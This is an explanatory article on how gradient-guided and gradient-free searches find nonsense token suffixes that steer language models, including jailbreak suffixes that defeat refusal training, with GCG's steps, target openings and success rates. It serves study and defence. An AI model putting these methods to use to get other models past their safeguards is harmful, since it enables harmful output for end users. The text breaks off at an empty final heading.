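# Nonsense token sequences that steer language models: how they are found and what they reveal

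## What is a nonsense token sequence, and how does a model read it?

A nonsense token sequence is a short run of text fragments that people cannot read as language, chosen by a search program because it steers a language model towards a particular output. In a harmless example from *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023), a program searched for another prompt that would draw the same answers from Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model, as the request "Describe the star formation process". The program returned "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect". A person could follow little of this apart from "of stars", and three of the letters are Cyrillic.

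The researchers compared the two prompts using Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when both prompts lead to the same distribution of answers and grows as the distributions move apart. The garbled prompt scored 4.4 against the original. GPT-4, given 100 of the answers and asked to guess the question behind them, produced "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which scored 16.3. By this measure, the gibberish was a closer substitute for the original than a sensible English question was. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the program adjusted its prompt to lower an estimate of this divergence, while GPT-4 had only one guess.

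Nonsense sequences became well known because they can make chat models comply with requests they normally refuse. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) often achieved this by placing the sequences after such requests. A nonsense sequence in that position is called a suffix (older papers also say "trigger"). Both examples come from a search algorithm called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which most later methods build on.

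### From text to numbers

A language model reads text as tokens, each of which may be a word, a piece of a word, a symbol or a single byte. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses ten models with vocabularies of about 32,000 to 262,000 entries.

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from the smallest units and repeatedly merges neighbouring pairs, following a ranked list of merge rules learned from a body of text, until no rule applies. It does not always split words where a reader would. In the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, "thanks" is a single token, number 27547, while "Thing" is split into "T" and "hing" (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*).

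Each token number points to one row of a large table inside the model. The row is the token's embedding, a list of numbers set during training, and the rest of the network receives only these embeddings. The network uses them to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. To write a reply, the system picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the token sequence, and runs the network again.

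Nothing in this procedure checks whether the input is language. The network accepts any list of valid token numbers in any order, and "Produ" has an embedding just as "Describe" does. Softmax gives every token some probability of coming next, whatever came before it, because *e* to any power is greater than zero. Every possible sequence therefore has some probability of occurring. Vieira and colleagues regard this as a defect, because models waste probability on token strings that could never appear in their training data. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) contrast the sentence "all of a sudden I notice three guys standing on the sidewalk" with the same words in scrambled order. A good model processes both versions in the same way but gives the scrambled one a much lower probability.

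A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different sequences of 20 tokens, the length Zou and colleagues used. Only a tiny share of these would pass for text in any language, and ordinary use and testing don't cover the rest.

There is some evidence that models can process unfamiliar token sequences in an orderly way, as well as accept them. The same text can usually be cut into tokens in many ways, but the tokenizer only ever produces one of them. A researcher can therefore feed a model "t" and "he" where training always supplied "the". *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that models could handle such cuts. Stronger models tended to do better, and performance fell as the cuts moved further from the usual ones. Models with only basic next-token training responded as if the text contained misspellings and went on to imitate the errors, whereas models with later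 training as assistants answered fluently. These experiments used meaningful text, so they do not explain how models respond to gibberish, but they make it less surprising that a chat model can give a fluent answer to a prompt like the one about stars.

A search program edits token numbers, but a user of a chat service types text. Because the same text can be cut into tokens in many ways, the tokenizer may cut it differently from the way the program did. Vieira and colleagues describe a round-trip test that converts the tokens to text, tokenizes the text again, and checks whether the same numbers come back.

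### Target, loss and perplexity

A search needs a number to improve. The usual starting point is a target string, the output whose probability the program tries to raise. Call the input tokens *x* and the target tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. The model supplies the probability of one token at a time, so the probability of the whole target is a product:

p(y₁ … yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

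Each factor asks how likely the next target token is, given the input and the part of the target already in place. The loss is the negative logarithm of this product:

loss = −log p(y₁ … yₙ | x)

Suppose the target has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The product is 1/64, or about 0.016, and the loss, its negative natural logarithm, is about 4.16. If a change to the input raised each probability to 0.9, the product would rise to 0.729 and the loss would fall to about 0.32. A loss of zero would mean the model was certain to produce the target. The loss uses logarithms because a product of many probabilities soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

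The target can be part of an answer or a set of answers. Work on refusals commonly uses just the opening words of a compliant reply. For the star-formation prompt, the program added up the losses for 100 sampled answers, so it searched for an input that made all of them likely.

Perplexity, calculated from the same probabilities, measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, adjusted for the text's length. Jurafsky and Martin define it as the *n*th root of the inverse of the text's probability, where *n* is the number of tokens. For the three probabilities above, that is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. (Dividing the loss by three and raising *e* to the result also gives 4.) A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would have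 a perplexity of 32,000 on any text.

In this field, loss and perplexity usually describe different stretches of text. The loss measures how unlikely the target reply is, given the input. Perplexity, when people use it to screen inputs, measures how unlikely the input itself is. A typical nonsense sequence gives a low loss on its target but has a very high perplexity, because almost no token in it is likely to follow the one before. Perplexity also depends on the model that computes it, and Jurafsky and Martin warn that figures from two models are comparable only if their vocabularies are identical. A cut-off that separates prose from gibberish on one model may therefore be wrong for another.

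### Refusal, access and success

Before releasing a chat model, developers train it to refuse harmful requests. Usually, people compare sample replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the chat model to produce replies that the second model scores highly, which are refusals when the request is harmful. This training makes harmful replies less likely but does not reduce their probability to zero. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier conjecture that if training weakens an unwanted behaviour without removing it, some prompt will still bring it back. Their own results are consistent with the conjecture but do not prove it.

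In a chat product, the user controls only part of what the model receives. The software surrounds the user's message with the developer's instructions and markers showing whose turn it is. A suffix therefore sits inside a longer list of tokens, after the request and before the start of the reply.

A searcher's options depend on their access to the model. White-box access means having the model's weights, and therefore its gradients, which are estimates of how fast the loss changes as each input value changes. Black-box access means seeing only the outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that models with published weights readily offer white-box access, while outsiders can reach a closed model only through its programming interface. Some services return token probabilities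 along with the text, which gives a black-box searcher much more information. The taxonomy lists withholding these probabilities as a possible protection.

Attack success rate is the share of test requests on which a sequence produces the intended behaviour, as judged by a stated rule. The rate depends on that rule, and Zou and colleagues used two. They counted only an exact match when they wanted a specific string. When they wanted the model to comply with a request, they counted any reasonable attempt to do so, which could require human judgement. The rate also depends on how many sequences are tried per request. In their 2023 tests on GPT-4, the best single suffix succeeded on 34.5 per cent of requests, but the rate was 46.9 per cent when they tried several suffixes and counted a success if any of them worked.

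A sequence is universal if it works across many requests on one model. Zou and colleagues tested for this by searching for one suffix using 25 requests and then trying it on 100 others. A sequence transfers if it works on a model that was not used in the search. A universal suffix may still fail on every other model. Transfer matters because someone can search with white-box access to a public model and then try the result on a model that offers only black-box access.

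### Three things that are easily confused with nonsense sequences

A jailbreak is any prompt meant to get round the restrictions on a model's output. In the familiar kind, the writer tries to persuade the model by inventing a role for it to play or by putting the request in a form that refusal training did not cover. Vassilev and colleagues class these as manual methods, separate from optimisation-based attacks, which include suffix searches. A person can generally read a persuasive jailbreak and see what it is for. This distinguishes it from a nonsense sequence more reliably than human authorship does, because one language model can now write persuasive prompts against another with no person involved. Not every nonsense sequence is a jailbreak, as the prompt about stars shows.

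Glitch tokens also look like gibberish and cause strange behaviour, but they are different from nonsense sequences. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, define them as tokens that are in the vocabulary but were nearly or entirely absent from the model's training. They arise because developers usually build the tokenizer separately, from a different and smaller collection of text. A username that is common in that collection can become a single token even if it is very rare in the model's training data. In many designs, the embedding of a token that never appears in training stays close to its arbitrary starting value or shrinks towards zero, so the network receives a vector with no learned meaning. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which Land and Bartolo confirmed as under-trained in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. Both models use the same tokenizer, which suggests that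 the difference comes from their training data.

Glitch tokens are still a problem. Tang and colleagues cite reports of them in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, and show a model that describes an icon library when asked about "fort awesome" but a fort-building game when the space is missing. How common they are depends heavily on the definition. Land and Bartolo's checks typically confirmed between 0.1 and 1 per cent of a vocabulary as glitch tokens, including 556 tokens in Llama 3 8B. Tang and colleagues found 22,026 in Llama 3.1 8B, about 17 per cent of a vocabulary of the same size, because they included every token that the model failed to repeat, spell or count the letters in. Models can be bad at counting letters even in common words, so the larger figure probably reflects much more than gaps in training.

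A glitch token causes unintended behavior on its own, whereas a search program selects tokens for their joint effect on a chosen target. The search can work without rare tokens. When Melamed and colleagues removed about 15,000 of Vicuna's 32,000 tokens, keeping those that occur in a sample of English, the search did about as well as before. The categories can overlap, since a search program can pick a glitch token if it lowers the loss.

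The third source of confusion is text hidden in invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes some that screens don't show. Someone can encode a plain instruction in these characters and paste it into a document. A human reader sees a blank, but the tokenizer still converts the characters. Unlike a nonsense sequence, which is visible and can't be decoded into a sentence, the hidden message is ordinary language that anyone can read after decoding it.

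### How they differ from adversarial images

Research on nonsense sequences grew out of work on adversarial images, which are pictures altered so that a program misclassifies them. A well-known example is a stop sign altered so that a vision system labels it a speed-limit sign. An image reaches the model as a grid of brightness values, and a program can shift each value by an amount too small for the eye to notice. Zou and colleagues point out that text has no real equivalent. A program can only replace one token with another, and a reader can nearly always see the replacement. Someone with white-box access could shift the embeddings by tiny amounts instead, but the shifted values would usually match no token in the vocabulary, and public chat services accept only text.

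The difference affects what counts as a failure. When a slightly altered image still shows a stop sign, a classifier that labels it as something else must be wrong. Researchers attacking text classifiers needed a similar limit on their changes, such as swapping words only for synonyms, because a free rewrite could actually turn a favourable film review into a hostile one. Zou and colleagues argue that attacks on refusals need no such limit. In principle, no added text should lead a model to produce content it has been trained to withhold, so the suffix can be as long and odd as the searcher likes. A person inspecting the input can easily see a nonsense suffix, unlike the changes to an image, which can go unnoticed, but the suffix gives almost no clue to the output it was chosen to produce.

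## How does gradient-guided search find one?

The simplest search, which tries every possible sequence and keeps the one with the lowest loss, would take far too long. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ sequences of 20 tokens, and a computer testing a billion a second would need about 10⁸¹ seconds to test them all. Improving a sequence one token at a time is more realistic but still takes a lot of computation. Each of the 20 positions could hold any of 31,999 other tokens, which gives about 640,000 possible swaps, and the program would have to run the model on every altered text to be sure of making the best single change.

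Programs that alter images avoid this problem by computing the gradient, shifting every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeating. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, used this method on chat models that accept pictures and made them produce a chosen toxic phrase in every trial. Tokens can't be shifted slightly, because no token lies one per cent of the way from "cat" to "dog". The methods below therefore move only between real tokens and use the gradient to choose which swaps to test.

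### Estimating the effect of a swap

To get a gradient for tokens, the program writes each one as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The entry for the token in use is 1 and all the others are 0. Multiplying this list by the embedding table picks out the token's row, so the network receives the same input as usual. Because the entries are ordinary numbers in the calculation, the program can compute how fast the loss would change if any of them rose slightly. This works even though an entry of 0.01 corresponds to no real text.

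Suppose a position holds token *a*. Write *g*(*b*) for the gradient entry of token *b* at that position, which is the rate at which the loss changes as *b*'s entry rises. Replacing *a* with *b* takes *a*'s entry from 1 to 0 and *b*'s from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss is:

estimated change = g(b) − g(a)

If *g*(*a*) is 0.4 and *g*(*b*) is −0.7, replacing *a* with *b* should lower the loss by 1.1. The same estimate is the difference between the two tokens' embeddings multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding. This form makes it easier to see that the estimate assumes the slope at the current token stays the same all the way to the new one.

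The estimate takes very little compute. The program runs the network once on the text (a forward pass), then works back through the same calculation to get the gradient (a backward pass). The gradient has an entry for every token at every position, so these two passes give an estimate for all 640,000 swaps.

The gradient is unreliable because it describes very small changes, and replacing a whole token is a large one. It may therefore say little about the loss after the swap. Each estimate also assumes that the rest of the sequence stays the same, so two swaps that both look good may work badly together. Much of the progress between 2017 and 2023 came from finding better ways to use these estimates even though they are often wrong.

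### From HotFlip to ARCA

The estimate comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which used it to misspell news articles so that a classifier would mislabel them. The classifier read articles one character at a time and sorted them into four topics. In a sentence about the 100th birthday of the township of Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the classifier from "World", with 57 per cent confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95 per cent. HotFlip chose swaps that raised the loss on the correct topic. A search for a particular output uses the same formula but chooses swaps that lower the loss on that output.

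To combine several changes, HotFlip used beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial solutions at each stage instead of just one. It recomputed the gradient after each change and scored a series of changes by adding up their estimated effects. With a beam of ten and a limit of a tenth of the characters altered, the classifier misclassified more than 90 per cent of articles with at least 90 per cent confidence. The median accuracy of paid readers fell only from 87.5 per cent on the original articles to 85.7 per cent on the altered ones.

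HotFlip was much less successful with whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried it on film reviews, under rules meant to preserve each review's meaning, and found only 41 successful changes, covering 2 per cent of the reviews the classifier had labelled correctly.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues didn't require the added words to make sense. To find one sequence that would work on any input, they averaged the loss and its gradient over a batch of examples. Their search started from a filler such as "the the the" and repeatedly replaced its tokens. For film reviews it returned "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding those three words to the front of positive reviews lowered a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2 to 29.1 per cent. The researchers had barred words that express an opinion, because the search could otherwise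 have returned an insult. Accuracy fell to 46 per cent with one added word and to 13 per cent with ten.

The beam search used by Wallace and colleagues also relied less on the gradient than HotFlip did. Moving from left to right, it used the gradient only to shortlist tokens at each position, then compared the resulting sequences by their actual loss on the batch. Zou and colleagues credit this step to a method published a year later, but Wallace and colleagues had already used it.

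That later method was *AutoPrompt*. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) wanted to find out what a model had already learned from filling in blanks in text, not to make it fail. They suspected that clumsy prompts were hiding some of that knowledge. They added a few tokens and a blank after each film review, then classified the review as positive or negative by which words the model gave high probability in the blank. The best prompt for RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in blanks, was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". It classified 91.4 per cent of test reviews correctly, against 85.2 per cent for the handwritten "this movie was". For BERT, a smaller model, the figures were 82.3 and 63.2 per cent.

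AutoPrompt works on one position at a time. It uses the gradient from one batch of examples to shortlist the *k* most promising tokens for that position (*k* was 10 or 100 in the film-review search). It then runs the model on a separate batch with each of these tokens in place and keeps the best one. Using a separate batch reduces the chance of choosing a token because of some peculiarity of the batch that produced the gradient.

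The next method, ARCA, improved the shortlist. Jones, Dragan and colleagues built it to find unwanted behaviour in models before release (*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, 2023). Earlier methods measured the slope at the token already in place. ARCA puts several random tokens in that position, measures the slope at each, and averages the results. Jones and colleagues suggest that this reduces noise and gives a better estimate of the loss across the whole vocabulary. The extra slopes add little computing time, because a computer can process them in one batch.

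In one test, ARCA and AutoPrompt searched for prompts that GPT-2 would complete with the name of a serving US senator. ARCA succeeded in 72 per cent of runs and AutoPrompt in 58 per cent. When the prompts could contain only lower-case tokens, which rules out simple lists of names, the rates fell to 55 and 30 per cent. Some of the prompts were almost readable. For instance, "Florida governor" produced "Rick Scott", who had held that office before entering the Senate.

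ARCA can also search for a prompt and an output together, which is useful when the searcher wants a certain kind of output but has no exact string in mind. The ordinary gradient guides this search poorly because, for an output token, it reflects how the token affects later tokens but not how likely the token itself is, so it is zero for the last token. ARCA therefore adds the model's next-token probabilities, which it can compute exactly. In a search for French or German prompts that GPT-2 would continue in English, AutoPrompt found none, while ARCA found some, including "faire affluent lieu versdu", which GPT-2 continued with "is of the poor". Adding the probabilities makes no difference when the target is fixed, as in the senators test, so ARCA's lead there must come from the averaging.

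### Failure on chat models

These methods had been of little use against models trained to refuse. Carlini and colleagues tested ARCA and an alternative called GBDA, which adjusts probabilities over tokens at each position instead of swapping tokens directly. Each search could choose up to 30 tokens and succeeded if the reply contained a specified toxic word or phrase. The task was harder than the ones ARCA was built for because chat markers came after the user's message, so the search couldn't control the text immediately before the reply.

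When the sequence came after the question, ARCA succeeded 84 per cent of the time on GPT-2, which has no safety training, and 61 per cent on LLaMA, the model Vicuna is based on. On Vicuna, ARCA succeeded 8 per cent of the time and GBDA 1 per cent.

Either Vicuna's training had made it robust, or the searches were too weak to find sequences that existed. To find out which, the researchers built a set of problems that they knew had solutions. GPT-2 nearly always follows the word "Barack" with "Obama", but if "The first name [" comes before "Barack", it may produce a closing bracket instead. The researchers tried huge numbers of contexts and found many rare outputs like this, each produced by at least one short context. They then tested whether the searches could produce the same outputs using the same number of tokens.

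ARCA solved 11.1 per cent of these problems and GBDA 3.1 per cent. With ten times as many tokens, ARCA reached only 30.6 per cent. Since both methods miss most of the solutions on GPT-2, failing to find any on Vicuna wouldn't show that none exist. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would succeed against models like Vicuna, partly because their image experiments had already found inputs to the network that produced the unwanted text. GCG, which Carlini and Nasr also worked on, confirmed this later in 2023.

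### Choosing the target

Before searching for a suffix that makes a model answer a request, the program needs a target string. A complete answer would be a poor choice because most requests have many acceptable answers, and the model may hardly ever produce the one the searcher wrote. A complete answer also ties the search to a single request.

Zou and colleagues used the opening of a compliant reply instead. For a request for a rye bread recipe, the target would be something like "Sure, here is a recipe for rye bread". The loss covers only those words. The search relies on the model to continue with the recipe, which is reasonable to expect because a refusal is unlikely to follow such an opening. Carlini and colleagues had similarly found that once their models started producing toxic text, they continued to produce it.

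A fixed opening also saves a lot of computation. Because the target is known in advance, the program can append it to the input and compute the probabilities of all its tokens in one forward pass. To evaluate a real reply, the program would have to generate it token by token and then score it.

The target repeats the request after "Sure" because a suffix can make "Sure" likely just by changing the subject. Zou and colleagues give the example of a suffix amounting to "Nevermind, tell me a joke". The model would readily begin with "Sure", so the loss on that token would be low, but the user would get a joke instead of a recipe. Such a suffix would also make the words "a recipe for rye bread" less likely, which would raise the loss on the full target.

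Even the longer target covers only the beginning of the reply. A model can produce that opening and then go wrong or refuse, so researchers have to judge the full replies separately.

### GCG step by step

GCG starts with a request, a target and a suffix of placeholders, such as a row of exclamation marks. In the 2023 tests the suffix had 20 tokens, and each step of the search went as follows:

1. The program runs the model on the request, the current suffix and the target, and computes the gradient entry for every token in the vocabulary at each of the 20 positions.
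2. At each position, it shortlists the 256 tokens with the most negative entries. It has no need to subtract the current token's entry, which is the same for every candidate at that position. The 20 shortlists together contain 5,120 possible swaps.
3. It draws 512 swaps at random, picking a position each time and then a token from that position's shortlist. Each swap gives a new suffix that differs from the current one by a single token.
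4. It runs the model on all 512 new suffixes and computes the exact loss of each.
5. It keeps the suffix with the lowest loss and returns to the first step.

After 500 steps, the program has made about 256,000 exact evaluations. That is fewer than it would need to check every possible swap once, and a tiny fraction of the 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes.

The method is greedy, meaning it takes the best available option at each step and never backtracks. The published algorithm compares the 512 new suffixes only with each other, not with the one they came from. If all of them are worse than the current suffix, it still switches to the best of them, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

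Very little of GCG was new. Its gradient estimate comes from HotFlip, and AutoPrompt had already combined a shortlist with exact evaluation. The main difference is that AutoPrompt picks one position before testing any tokens, while GCG tests swaps across all positions and keeps the best one.

### A worked example

In a toy example, the vocabulary has five tokens, A to E, and the sequence has two positions, which currently hold A and D. The target is "Good morning", and the loss is 3.0, which means the target has a probability of *e*⁻³·⁰, or 5.0 per cent.

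All the numbers in this example are invented. The gradient entries for the current tokens are 0.4 for A at position 1 and 0.1 for D at position 2. The program shortlists two replacements at each position.

| Swap | Estimated change (new entry minus old) | Predicted loss | Actual loss | Actual probability of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1, A to B | −0.7 − 0.4 = −1.1 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 4.1% |
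| Position 1, A to C | −0.2 − 0.4 = −0.6 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 7.4% |
| Position 2, D to E | −0.6 − 0.1 = −0.7 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 16.5% |
| Position 2, D to B | −0.3 − 0.1 = −0.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 6.7% |

HotFlip, in its simple greedy form, chooses the swap with the best estimate, which is B at position 1. The estimate puts the probability of "Good morning" at 15 per cent after the swap, but it actually falls to 4.1 per cent. AutoPrompt, if it is working on position 1, computes the exact loss for B and C, which shows that B is a mistake, and takes C, raising the probability to 7.4 per cent. GCG measures all four swaps and takes E at position 2, which more than triples the original probability, to 16.5 per cent. E had only the second-best estimate, so the gradient alone would not have picked it.

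The program would then compute a new gradient, because the old entries for position 1 were computed with D at position 2. With E there instead, B might be a good choice after all.

How far the search has to go depends on how the model picks its tokens. If the model always picks the most probable token, a target probability above 50 per cent guarantees that it will produce the target, as Jones and colleagues point out. The target's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each at most 1, so if the product is above one half, each token's probability is too, which makes that token the model's top choice. This corresponds to a loss below about 0.69. The model often produces the target at much lower probabilities, since a token can be the most likely of thousands without having half of the total probability.

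The example slightly favors GCG, which gets four exact measurements to AutoPrompt's two. In the 2023 tests, both methods had 512 measurements per step, and GCG still did much better on some tasks. Zou and colleagues call the effect surprisingly large and don't explain it. One likely reason is that useful swaps are concentrated at a few positions. If only three of the 20 positions offered a good swap at a given step, AutoPrompt would usually be working on one of the other 17 and gain nothing. GCG's 512 draws would include about 77 at the three useful positions. The settings may also have widened the gap. If AutoPrompt drew its 512 candidates from a shortlist of 256 tokens at one position, as the published description implies, at least half of them were duplicates.

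### Many requests and several models

A suffix found for one request may depend on the wording of that request. To find a universal suffix, GCG uses several requests at once, each with its own target opening. It adds up their gradients to draw up the shortlists, and adds up their losses to choose among the candidates. For a suffix *s* and requests numbered 1 to *m*, the quantity to lower is:

total loss(s) = L₁(s) + L₂(s) + … + Lₘ(s)

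Here *L*₁ is the loss on the first request's target, and so on. Before adding the gradients, the program clips each one to a length of 1. Otherwise, a request whose gradient was ten times as long as the others would have ten times the influence on the shortlist of tokens. Clipping does not affect the final choice in each step, which depends on the exact losses.

The program begins with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on every request so far. Zou and colleagues found that this gave better results than searching on all the requests at once. It also reduces computation in the early stages, because the program has to try each candidate suffix on every request in use. A step takes 512 exact evaluations with one request and 12,800 with 25.

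The same sums can run over several models. This is simplest when the models share a tokenizer, because a one-hot gradient has one entry per vocabulary token, so the entries line up across models. Gradients with respect to embeddings can't be combined this way, since each model has its own embedding table. The researchers ran one search on 25 requests and four models together, hoping that a suffix that worked on all four would also work on others, and some did.

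### The 2023 results

The main white-box tests used Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, two small open chat models that are now outdated. Zou and colleagues ran GCG and AutoPrompt with the same settings of 20 tokens, 500 steps and 512 candidates per step.

In the strictest test, each method could choose the whole user message and had to make a model output one of 100 harmful strings exactly. The strings came from a collection with an average length of 16 tokens. In the other tests, the search added a suffix to a harmful request, and any reasonable attempt to comply counted as a success, so those figures reflect a looser standard.

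| Test | Model | GCG | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful string | Vicuna-7B | 88% | 25% |
| Exact harmful string | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 57% | 3% |
| Separate suffix for each request | Vicuna-7B | 99% | 95% |
| Separate suffix for each request | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 56% | 45% |
| One suffix, 100 held-out requests | Vicuna-7B | 98% | 98% |
| One suffix, 100 held-out requests | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 84% | 35% |

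One passage in the paper gives 55 per cent instead of 57 for exact strings on Llama-2. Neither GBDA nor PEZ, another method that works through embeddings, produced an exact string on either model.

GCG clearly outperformed the earlier methods on harder tasks. These included making a model produce an exact string, where a near miss doesn't count, and steering Llama-2, which resisted much better than Vicuna did. On Vicuna, GCG and AutoPrompt tied on held-out requests and were close on individual ones, so Zou and colleagues' claim that GCG uniformly outperformed the earlier methods is slightly too strong. Vicuna was apparently so easy to steer that AutoPrompt was already good enough, and the low success rates that Carlini and colleagues had reported for Vicuna owed a lot to the methods and the task they chose.

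Surprisingly, a single suffix found with 25 requests worked better on Llama-2 than suffixes tailored to individual requests. It worked on 84 per cent of requests not used in the search, while the tailored suffixes worked 56 per cent of the time. Perhaps searching on many requests helps the program avoid suffixes that make one particular opening likely without getting the model to continue. But the two figures are hard to compare because the tests used different sets of requests, and the single suffix may have been a lucky find.

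GCG changed little from earlier methods. Zou and colleagues suggest that nobody had tried it sooner because researchers were still thinking in terms of text classifiers, and because until shortly before 2023 few models were capable enough for attacks on refusals to be worth testing. GCG has since become the standard point of comparison, although it is no longer the strongest method of its kind. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) gave 14 search methods the same amount of computing on four newer open models. HotFlip came last, and GCG ranked behind some of its own variants.

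## Does the search need gradients, and which method works best?

GCG uses the gradient only to draw up its shortlists, and more than 99 per cent of its computing goes into testing candidates. *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026) counts a backward pass as twice the work of a forward pass. By that measure, the gradient takes as much computing as three forward passes at each step, while testing the candidates takes another 512. A program might therefore manage without the gradient, which would matter in practice because computing a gradient requires the model's weights.

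Researchers have published dozens of search methods since 2023. They fall into four families, which differ in how they handle the fact that tokens can't change gradually. Some methods keep GCG's token swaps but try to choose better ones. Relaxation methods search among blends of tokens, then round each blend to a real token. Gradient-free methods make random changes and keep the ones that help. Generators are language models trained on examples to write suffixes directly.

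### Choosing better swaps

The gradient can change a lot after a single swap. MAC, by Zhang and Wei, smooths out these changes using momentum, so each step also uses the gradients from earlier steps. With a momentum setting of 0.6, a gradient keeps 60 per cent of its original weight after one step, 36 per cent after two and about 8 per cent after five. A token that looks good once by chance is therefore less likely to reach the shortlist than one that keeps looking good.

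Sitawarin and colleagues designed PAL for models whose weights are hidden. PAL uses gradients from a public model to shortlist token swaps, then tests those swaps on the hidden model. If the weights are available, the same model can supply the gradients and test the swaps. PAL is then a version of GCG that samples its candidates slightly differently. It tests 128 candidates per step instead of 512, so it can run about four steps with the compute GCG uses for one.

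Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *TAO-Attack* to how GCG ranks tokens. GCG in effect multiplies a swap's alignment with the downhill direction by the distance between the two tokens' embeddings. A candidate 5 units away with an alignment of 0.3, where 1 is perfect, scores 1.5, while one 1.5 units away with an alignment of 0.9 scores 1.35. GCG therefore ranks the distant token higher, even though that swap is poorly aligned with the downhill direction and the slope is less reliable over long distances. TAO considers alignment and distance separately.

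*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that turns the gradient entries into probabilities and draws tokens at random using those probabilities, instead of always shortlisting the best. Lower-ranked tokens can also be chosen, which is meant to keep the search from settling on a poor suffix too early.

### Searching between tokens

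Relaxation methods let each position hold a blend of token embeddings, such as 60 per cent of one and 40 per cent of another. The program can then follow the gradient in small steps, as it would with an image, but it eventually has to replace each blend with a real token.

Rounding can destroy a good solution. In an invented example with one position, each token's embedding is a single number.

| Point | Position on the line | Loss | Probability of target |
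|---|---|---|---|
| Token A (start) | 0 | 3.0 | 5% |
| Blend of A and B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 82% |
| Token B | 1 | 3.4 | 3% |
| Token C | 2 | 1.5 | 22% |

Starting from A, the program follows the slope down to 0.6, where the target is very likely. The nearest real token is B, and rounding to it leaves the target less likely than it was at the start. A program that tested only real tokens would have chosen C. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, call the loss from rounding the "projection gap". It is probably worse in a sequence of 20 tokens, because rounding changes every position at once, and each position was adjusted to suit the blends that rounding has replaced at the others.

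Relaxation methods try to limit the damage in different ways:

- **GBDA**, which adjusts probabilities over tokens, finishes by drawing a number of complete sequences and keeping the one with the lowest loss.
- **PEZ** rounds at every step. It stores a blend but computes the gradient at the nearest real tokens, then uses that gradient to adjust the blend.
- **Projected gradient descent** stores a weight for every token at each position. After each step, it corrects the weights so that none is negative and they still add up to 1.
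- **Soft-GCG**, by Cakar and colleagues, gradually forces each blend towards a single token.

Soft-GCG does this with a temperature setting. It divides the token scores by the temperature before applying softmax. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, a temperature of 2 gives them shares of 62 and 38 per cent, while a temperature of 0.1 gives the first token more than 99.99 per cent. The search starts at a high temperature, so that the blends can shift easily, and ends at a low one, so that rounding them to single tokens changes little.

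Cakar and colleagues report that Soft-GCG succeeded more often than GCG and was 33 times faster, taking 2.5 minutes instead of 81. The speed-up is believable because each Soft-GCG step needs one forward and one backward pass and doesn't test candidates. In shorter runs of 500 steps, with GCG testing 128 candidates per step, they measured a speed-up of about 43 times, close to the roughly 44 times expected from the number of passes.

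The evidence that Soft-GCG succeeds more often is weaker. It comes from a test of one suffix per configuration on Llama-2-7B, in which any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success. In another experiment in the same paper, GCG had a success rate of 76 per cent under that rule, but requests with no suffix also had a rate of 39 per cent. Two classifiers that judged the content of the replies found no successes in either case. Even under the lenient rule, Soft-GCG's success rate on the newer Gemma 3 models fell from 58 per cent at one billion parameters to 34 per cent at four billion and zero at 12 billion.

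### Searching without gradients

The simplest gradient-free method is random search, which changes some tokens at random, tests the results and keeps the best. A version by Andriushchenko and colleagues replaces a block of four neighbouring tokens at first and shorter blocks later. Genetic search keeps a population of sequences, combines parts of the better ones and adds random changes.

BEAST builds a sequence from left to right instead of improving a full one, taking its candidates from the model's own next-token predictions. With the usual settings, each step tries 15 continuations of each of 15 partial sequences and keeps the 15 with the lowest loss out of the resulting 225. A 20-token sequence needs about 4,500 tests, compared with 256,000 for a full run of GCG. Because every token comes from the model's predictions at that point, the result should look less like gibberish than GCG's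 output.

RAL is PAL with the gradient replaced by random numbers, which makes it the most informative method for judging what gradients add. It still shortlists candidates and tests them, but the shortlists contain no information about the model.

None of these methods needs the model's weights, but most need the probability of every target token, including tokens the model would not have generated. Many chat services don't provide these probabilities.

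### Training a model to write suffixes

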